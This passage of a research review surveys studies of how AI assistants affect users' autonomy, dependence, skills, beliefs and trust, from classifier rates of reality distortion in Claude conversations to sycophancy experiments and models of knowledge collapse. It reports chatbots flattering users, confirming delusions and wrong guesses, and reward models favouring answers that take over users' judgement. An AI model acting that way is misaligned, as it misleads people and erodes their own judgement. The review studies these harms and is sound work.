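Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about healthcare and about 5% of those about society and culture. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%.

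Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it for daily life, and personal vulnerability. Potential distortion was mostly more common at higher levels of each factor. Severe dependence, where users say things like "I can't get through my day without you", appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

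A small language model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as routine technical help, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,233. To check the larger model, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. The model matched 74% of these labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is a fairly easy standard to meet, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "moderate" would do so for every label except "none".

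This check also can't establish how accurate the severe rates are. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion. If the model wrongly gave that rating to just 1% of the conversations it classified, it would produce about 1,100 false severe ratings, and a sample of 50 is far too small to rule out a 1% error rate. The first filter also caused errors in the other direction by removing about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have flagged as moderate or severe. The summaries of severe conversations describe many clear cases, so the problem exists, but the rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

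Some users appeared to have acted on a distortion. The researchers found signs of this in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message never tell Claude.

Sharma and colleagues' study is limited as a measure of autonomy mainly because it treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow one person from month to month. They found that flagged conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. However, they compared different conversations from whichever users chose to give feedback, so the trend can't show that any individual changed. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

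### Why the objective does not correct the problem

Adversarial search relies on people rejecting bad outputs, but users tended to approve of these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of all ratings were positive, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for every type of distortion. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to favour these conversations.

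Approval fell below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above it when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. The method partly explains the fall, because the researchers often identified misguided actions by users' expressions of regret. Still, the fall shows why it matters when ratings are collected. If someone approves of a draft message on Monday, sends it, and regrets it by Thursday, Monday's rating can't capture the regret.

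The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, and sampled 32 answers to each. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates hardly changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. That share would have fallen if the reward model penalised such answers. An objective that leaves out a value would produce a nearly constant share, because the score would neither reward nor penalise the behaviour consistently.

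In one of the researchers' examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. A second also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The reward model gave the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, they predict that people would prefer the first answer about 73% of the time.

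The researchers picked this example to show the reward model favouring the commanding answer, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens. Whether the command harms anyone is also debatable, since a hungry person asked for a decision about lunch and got a sensible one. The researchers report that their automated grader sometimes distinguished between answers with identical advice only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who rewarded answers for passing this grader might get more of those phrases without any gain in users' autonomy.

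### Trials that follow people for weeks

Researchers can observe change by following the same people over time, and random assignment helps them establish its cause. Several recent trials have done both, mostly measuring emotional dependence and attachment, which are relevant to whether people could stop using the AI.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The trial used published questionnaires to measure emotional dependence and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being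 on ChatGPT*, 2025).

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. The researchers did not assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. At equal usage, both voice groups were slightly less dependent than the text group. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice against a little over four with text, and comparing the groups at equal usage leaves out any harm caused by that extra time. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effect of four weeks of use compared with none.

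In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to one that actively sought a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

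People who talked with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and reported relying on the model about 3 points more. They also became 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future. At the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

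Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. That figure alone proves little, because they sorted everyone into four groups by how wanting and liking changed, and random changes would also put some people in this group. Comparing the randomly assigned versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who received a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern.

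The same trial estimated that warmth had zero effect on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average effect over four weeks must be very small. The effect on social health was also insignificant. These averages could still hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, in which they asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. This is weaker evidence of safety than Kirk and colleagues' result because the trial was small. A trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard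 deviations. With about 78 people per group, this one could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.45 standard deviations.

Four weeks after their trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they were still chatting with the chatbot or playing the word games, an unusually direct measure of whether people could stop. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Without that comparison, any continued chatting might have looked like dependence. But people who chat because researchers pay them may find it easier to stop than people who sought out a companion.

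*Living with AI Companions (2026)* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439, roughly a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the 63% who did not return, but the results could still be biased if people whose dependence had grown were especially likely or unlikely to answer. The study also did not assign levels of use at random, so it cannot establish that companionship caused the lower well-being.

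Advice about people's lives is closer to the example of the two-year user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a survey, and the third's had neither. How useful, competent and close people found the AI changed mainly with repeated use, whichever chatbot they had. Because all three groups used a chatbot, the design isolates the effect of personalisation better than the effect of use itself.

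Akbulut and colleagues also tested reliance through behaviour. After the last session, participants had to submit unusual uses for a household object, and an AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible uses, so anyone who accepted an impossible one was trusting the AI at their own expense. Tests like this are useful because questionnaires may not capture what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything (2026)* found that existing scales for AI dependence did not match young adults' own accounts of dependence. How often people used a chatbot and how their use had changed seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length.

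### Testing people after the tool is gone

An assistant can make people perform better while they use it and worse once they lose it. Measuring this takes a design that removes the tool:

1. Test everyone without the assistant.
2. Randomly assign some people to use it and others to work alone.
3. Give both groups the same practice tasks.
4. Remove the assistant.
5. Give both groups the same test, unaided.
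6. Repeat the test weeks later to see whether any difference lasts.

The effect of the assistant is then

effect = (after − before, with the assistant) − (after − before, alone).

This figure can have two different meanings. Suppose everyone scores 60 at the start. If the assisted group later scores 62 and the unassisted group 75, the effect is −13, but nobody has lost skill; the assisted group has missed the benefit of practice. If the assisted group instead falls to 47 while the unassisted group stays at 60, the effect is also −13, but the assisted group has lost skill. Researchers should therefore report each group's scores before and after, as well as the difference.

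*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

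| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / control group | Effect in standard deviations | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The second experiment gives the more reliable estimate for fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, a check that weak participants could pass with the AI's help but not alone. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably more skilled. When the researchers instead used a test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. A new trial would need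 about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

How well people later worked unaided may depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems unaided. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to learn.

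These experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the final test came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. They show a short-term effect on performance and, less consistently, on persistence. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect fades within hours or builds up over months. Their most cautious interpretation is that the AI displaced practice, so some people failed to gain a skill but nobody lost one.

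Other studies have mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification (2026)* summarises several. In one, unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' mathematics practice but lowered their later unaided scores, and a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. In another, programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. A third found immediate benefits from assistance and no later change in skill. The paper also reports a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying because these were experienced professionals doing their normal work, but other things may have changed over the same period.

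*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps? (2026)* reports a randomised experiment in which people who had used AI did no worse after losing access to it, and less-educated participants did modestly better. But the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just completed, so someone could answer them by remembering what the AI had explained, without being able to solve a new problem.

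When a reviewer has only usage data, differences between people who use an assistant and people who don't are hard to interpret. In the logic puzzle study in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. The AI may have reduced their learning, or weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help. The study does support the narrower conclusion that people's performance with AI overstated what they could do alone.

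### When handing over a decision is a choice

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that they show any loss of autonomy. People have always delegated tasks. A busy parent may be glad never to plan another meal, and a person who uses a calculator for fractions gains time for other things. On this view, using a tool and letting a skill fade can be an exercise of autonomy.

Sharma and colleagues largely agree. They note that a sailor who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. In their framework, losing a skill matters only if the person needs it to perceive the world accurately, judge what they value or act on those values. Conversely, someone can keep every skill and still send a message that doesn't express what they think. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from deference, since children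 reasonably defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. Deference becomes a problem when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions the person wouldn't endorse.

The lower scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments therefore aren't evidence of lost autonomy by themselves. The effect on autonomy depends on what else requires the skill. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions are a foundation for algebra, so a pupil who never learns them loses access to later subjects and perhaps careers. An adult who has finished school and has a calculator loses much less. For the two-year user, being unable to plan a meal is probably trivial, but being unable to tell whether a job appeals to them would affect almost every important decision they make.

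Researchers can test whether someone has chosen to defer by asking them at the start of a study which decisions they want to hand over. The two-year user could list decisions to hand over, such as meals and travel, and decisions to keep, such as family and work. Researchers could then measure what share of the decisions the assistant later makes is on the second list. If the share rises from 5% to 40%, the person has drifted from their plan. If the assistant makes hundreds of decisions but nearly all concern meals and travel, heavy use is what the person wanted.

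### Whose standard to use

People can change their minds, so a departure from an old list isn't always a loss. The user may have found advice about family helpful and now want more of it, but the assistant may also have shaped that wish. Kirk and colleagues found that people who felt sadder when conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship later, and that being assigned a warmer model increased that demand. Researchers who judge autonomy only by what people want now could approve of a dependence the system created, but judging only by what people wanted two years ago denies them the right to change.

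A measure can also be paternalistic if it treats the researcher's idea of a good life as the standard. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are something "each person must discover for themselves", so their scale gives its best rating to an assistant that helps users clarify their values without imposing a judgement. Someone from a tradition that prizes obedience to elders or religious teachers might reject this ideal and still live by their own deepest convictions. They could receive a worse rating for asking an assistant what their religion requires, even if they would endorse the answer years later.

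*Position* suggests letting users choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks with the user and a "coach" challenges them, and the user can always overrule the assistant's objections. Reviewers can then judge the assistant by the role the user chose. For example, a direct order to eat lunch would suit a concierge, while a coach that wrote every difficult message for the user would be failing in its role. But a choice made once in a settings menu can become outdated, so researchers would need to ask again.

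Researchers could randomly assign willing users to go without the assistant for several weeks, then compare their wishes, decisions and unaided skills with those of people who kept using it. If people on a break still want to delegate the same decisions, their preference is less likely to be a product of daily use. The share who return early would help show whether people can stop. It would be more informative alongside results from a group giving up some other useful tool, since people also return to tools simply because they work. Researchers should exclude anyone who relies on the assistant in a crisis and let everyone else return whenever they wish. Sharma and colleagues likewise put immediate safety before empowerment for people in acute distress.

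## Measuring epistemic health in people and groups

An assistant can make every member of a group better informed and still make the group more likely to be wrong. Reviewers therefore need to measure epistemic health separately in individuals and in groups.

### How a group can lose what its members gain

Suppose 101 engineers vote on whether a bridge design is safe. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one engineer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

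Σ C(101, k)·0.6ᵏ·0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98,

where the sum runs from k = 51 to 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k engineers from 101.

Now suppose the engineers all ask the same assistant, which is right 70% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each engineer's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the majority is now right only when the assistant is, so the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 70%. A reviewer who tested the engineers one at a time would report an improvement.

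The example assumes a question with two possible answers, equal votes, equal ability and no discussion. It also assumes that the engineers judge independently, which is the least realistic assumption. Colleagues share training and read the same reports, so a real group would usually start below 98%. The result also depends on how accurate the engineers and the assistant are. If each engineer were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and following the assistant would help a great deal. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would be more accurate than the independent majority in the example.

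Partial reliance can do nearly as much damage as complete reliance. If some engineers follow the assistant and the others judge for themselves, the majority's accuracy changes as follows.

| Engineers who follow the assistant | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 101 | 70% |

If 20 engineers follow the assistant, each of its mistakes produces 20 wrong votes. The other 81 engineers then need to cast 51 right ones, but on average they cast only 48.6. In a very large group, if more than one-sixth of members follow the assistant, the rest usually can't outvote its mistakes. If the assistant instead replaces a single engineer, the majority is still right about 98% of the time. A group can therefore use an assistant and keep most of its independence if members record their own answers first and count the assistant's answer as one vote.

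### A shared tool that leaves every firm worse off

In the bridge example, the engineers could see the problem and agree to vote separately. But in a competitive market, each firm may have good reason to adopt a shared tool even though all of them would do better without it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can happen.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

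For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. Recruiters and the algorithm both make errors when ranking them, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. (Statisticians call this the Mallows model.) The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

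| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm makes better hires with the algorithm than with recruiters, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and their hires average 61.8, although they would have averaged 62.1 if both firms had used recruiters. The algorithm raises the average for the firm that chooses first from 71.4 to 73.6. But the average for the firm that chooses second falls from 52.7 to 50.0, because it has to take the next name on the same list, with the same errors, instead of getting a fresh opinion from a separate recruiter.

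The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first candidate must be better, on average, than its second. This makes an independent ranking valuable. Second, a firm that chooses after a competitor must do better when the competitor's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall.

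The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other plausible models don't. In the standard Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, the second firm can do better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. A much more accurate algorithm also benefits both firms despite the shared errors.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, total value falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) likewise argues that the loss is modest when firms can choose freely whether to adopt the shared tool. In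 its simulations, the best results came from a shared tool that averaged all the firms' separate estimates. Sharing a tool is therefore less of a problem when the tool draws on many independent judgements than when it replaces them.

Language models may have trouble restoring variety once they agree. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people varied their choices when a game rewarded them for differing from each other, but language models kept making similar choices. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the models agreed strongly on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on market institutions. If a popular carrier fills up or raises its prices, for example, later customers have a reason to go elsewhere. A false claim, however, doesn't become harder to adopt as more people accept it.

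### How shared knowledge could collapse

The hiring model takes the information available to the firms as given. A model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, asks what happens if reliance on AI also reduces the supply of new knowledge. It works in five steps:

1. People need general knowledge, such as how investments work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will need the money. In the model, the second kind is useless without the first.
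2. Learning takes effort. It teaches people about their own situation and, as a by-product, adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit them, so they ignore it when deciding how much to learn.
3. The world changes, so shared knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.
4. AI gives people good advice about their own situation, so they make less effort to learn.
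5. Shared knowledge shrinks. This makes learning less useful, so the next generation makes even less effort.

The stock of shared knowledge, X, is measured by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the errors. If c is what one generation's learning adds and d is how much the world changes, the next generation's stock is given by

1/X_next = 1/(X + c) + d.

Suppose X is 1 and d is 0.25. The community must add 0.33 in each generation to keep the stock at 1. If AI permanently halves that contribution, the stock settles at about 0.74. This is a serious loss, but the stock collapses only if the feedback in step 5 is strong.

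The strength of the feedback depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut back when learning becomes less rewarding. When shared knowledge (X) is low, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than required effort as X shrinks, and the remaining knowledge is lost. At an elasticity of exactly 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by about 34%.

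Below this threshold, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of knowledge but doesn't destroy it. Above it, the community's stock of knowledge sustains itself only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise disappears. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and sufficiently accurate AI causes collapse from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, under a technical condition, a little accuracy can improve long-run welfare but a great deal reduces it. Better sharing of human knowledge always helps.

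The model's main assumption is that AI replaces people's effort without replacing what that effort adds to shared knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting AI generate knowledge itself, some shared knowledge survives even in the worst case. They also cite AI's contribution to protein design as an example of AI adding to general knowledge. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre that published the paper, notes that collapse is less likely in professions with compulsory training, because people there can't reduce their learning as sharply.

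Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real communities include older people who can teach what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the stability results. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, also denies that catastrophe is inevitable and recommends better ways of pooling verified human knowledge. The summary mentions a cap on the accuracy of AI advice as a possible policy, but the model is a weak basis for one until researchers have measured how elastic learning is in real communities. Reviewers can still use the model as a reason to measure what people add to shared knowledge, as well as how well they decide.

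A second model concerns AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the results back to them. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions. They also find that replacing several specialised local systems with one global system worsens learning about at least one subject.

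### What agreeable chatbots do to beliefs

These models describe groups, but some of the best experiments study individuals. Most of these experiments examine *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In some of the Claude conversations described earlier, the assistant confirmed a delusion, but a transcript, unlike an experiment, can't show how a user's beliefs would have developed otherwise.

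Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle in which they saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied further examples, and participants stated their current guess and how likely it was to be right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that chose examples in different ways.

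| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. With a fifth version, told to praise participants, 11.8% found the rule. Every example followed the rule, so a reviewer who checked each reply for accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

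Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person could be misled in this way. Suppose users think two explanations are equally likely, and half of them suggest one to the chatbot while the other half suggest the other. The chatbot gives every user three examples, each four times as likely if that user's explanation is true as if the other one is. Users who believe the examples are a fair sample multiply their odds by four each time and end up 98.5% sure of their explanation. Half of them are still wrong, so the group has learned nothing.

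The puzzle was abstract, and nothing important depended on the answer. More people also dropped out of the random-examples group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. Even if all the dropouts had failed to find the rule, the success rate with random examples would still have been about 25%. A larger limitation is that everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can compare ways of choosing evidence but can't show whether people would have done better alone.

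Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts, where willingness to reconsider matters a great deal. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

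They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in one of four disputes and read a single reply. It made no significant difference whether people were told the reply came from an AI or a person, or whether its tone was warmer or more neutral.

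In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so they couldn't tell which participants were right to be more certain. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. All three experiments compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one, so they show that a chatbot's agreement affects people but don't show how using AI compares with not using it.

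The same caution applies to political beliefs. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models, which were not instructed to be agreeable, had no effect on attitudes in those experiments.

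### When advice improves beliefs

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. They gave 1,510 Americans ten of 30 decisions each, such as forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to have no conversation, talk to an ordinary chatbot or talk to a chatbot told to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

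The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, it moved people away from that leaning. Without a conversation, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

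The likely explanation is that the chatbot also mentioned points people had overlooked. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and the effect on the gap nearly disappeared. The sycophantic version also tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary one and raise people's certainty more, so it may make them worse at judging how much they know.

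Conlon and Schwardmann's results are good evidence that ordinary AI advice can improve individual decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But people's choices may converge because they have learned the same fact or because they have accepted the same mistake, so convergence isn't always a sign of epistemic health. The fall in errors suggests learning, but as the bridge example shows, individual errors can become rarer while shared errors become more common. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity, such as politics or personal conflict.

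Newer models don't appear to be steadily making these problems worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no significant rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024. In the Copenhagen study of model answers, newer models generally gave a wider range of claims than older ones, though the one-word census found no general improvement.

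### What happens to shared sources

People who get help from an assistant may stop asking questions in public, where the answers would have helped others. The best-known case is the programming forum Stack Overflow, where Kallel reports a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite research that links the forum's decline to programmers turning to AI instead. They also cite a study of Wikipedia, which found that people read less and wrote less new material in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an encyclopedia.

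The Wikipedia comparison is more informative than a before-and-after count because a site can decline for many reasons. If activity falls only on subjects that chatbots handle well, AI is a more likely cause. Reviewers studying a company's internal forum could likewise compare questions an assistant can answer with questions it can't, such as those about a new machine it has no information on.

Activity can also fall without any loss of knowledge. If a forum gets 25% fewer questions and all the missing ones would have been duplicates, readers have lost nothing. Reviewers should therefore count questions that hadn't been answered before, and check how many received a correct answer and how quickly. If those numbers hold steady while the total falls, the forum may even have become easier to use.

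In science, reviewers also need to distinguish each researcher's output from the range of topics the field covers. AI could double the number of papers each researcher writes while the effective number of topics across the field falls from 50 to 40. Reviewers can calculate this number in the same way as the effective number of views, and compare it before and after researchers adopted AI. They also need to check whether the field has abandoned promising topics or only dead ends.

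### What to track

The first thing to track is whether people make the same mistakes. If two people are wrong with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on the same question with probability e₁₂, the correlation of their errors is

ρ = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose two analysts are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In a group of n people whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the share of right answers varies about as much as it would among n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, the share among the 101 engineers varies about as much as it would among nine independent ones.

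Errors also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone, so the baseline should be how strongly errors correlate among similar people who answer the same questions without the assistant. When a question has several wrong answers, reviewers should record which one people choose. If people who work alone make five different mistakes and people with the assistant all make the same one, the assistant is the likely source of that mistake.

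Calibration is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Suppose a team was right 60% of the time and 65% sure on average before it used an assistant, and is now right 70% of the time and 90% sure. Its accuracy has improved, but its overconfidence has grown from 5 percentage points to 20. Such a team may skip checks that would have caught important errors.

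Conversation can change confidence quickly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which assistants argued for assigned answers to factual questions. People adopted the assigned answer 79% of the time, and their confidence moved towards it by 33 percentage points on average. On one set of questions, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. The researchers had selected questions partly by how confident people were, so some of this rise might have occurred if people had just been asked again. Reviewers can measure that effect by asking a comparison group the same questions twice without a conversation in between.

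Correction rates show whether people still find and fix mistakes. In the office with the monthly figures, a reviewer could plant 20 errors among 400 figures, with the manager's consent, and remove any remaining errors before anyone uses the figures. If staff caught 16 before they had the assistant and catch 5 now, checking has declined. The reviewer should also count how often staff "correct" figures that were right, because someone who changes their mind at every challenge will abandon many true beliefs along with many false ones.

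Reviewers can count how many independent sources people consult. Three news articles based on one press release count as one source, and so do three answers from the same assistant. Li and colleagues note that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, even though it adds no evidence. Different assistants count as separate sources only to the extent that their errors differ, which reviewers can check with the correlation formula. To test whether people notice the difference, reviewers could show them one claim supported by three copies of the same report and another supported by three separate investigations, then compare their confidence in each.

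A trial of these measures should randomly assign whole groups, such as offices or school classes, to use the assistant or go without it. If only half of an office has the assistant, those staff will share its answers with their colleagues, and the comparison will understate its effect. Assigning whole groups makes trials expensive. A company with 1,000 staff in 20 offices has only 20 groups to compare, so it may need to run the trial for longer or join with other companies to detect anything but a large change.

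## Measuring trust over the long run

If office staff check an assistant's figures less often than they did last year, they may have become careless, or they may have learned that the figures are nearly always right. Reviewers can't tell which without knowing how accurate the figures are.

### Trust, trustworthiness and continued use

Trustworthiness is how reliably a system does what its users need. Trust is how willing people are to rely on it, and continued use is whether they come back. Someone may distrust a translation app but open it every day because they have nothing better, while someone else may trust an accountant completely and visit once a year.

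Good trust rises and falls with actual reliability. Reviewers can work out how much checking a given level of reliability justifies. If checking an answer costs c, an uncaught mistake costs L, and a check always finds the mistake, then checking is worthwhile whenever

(1 − r)·L > c,

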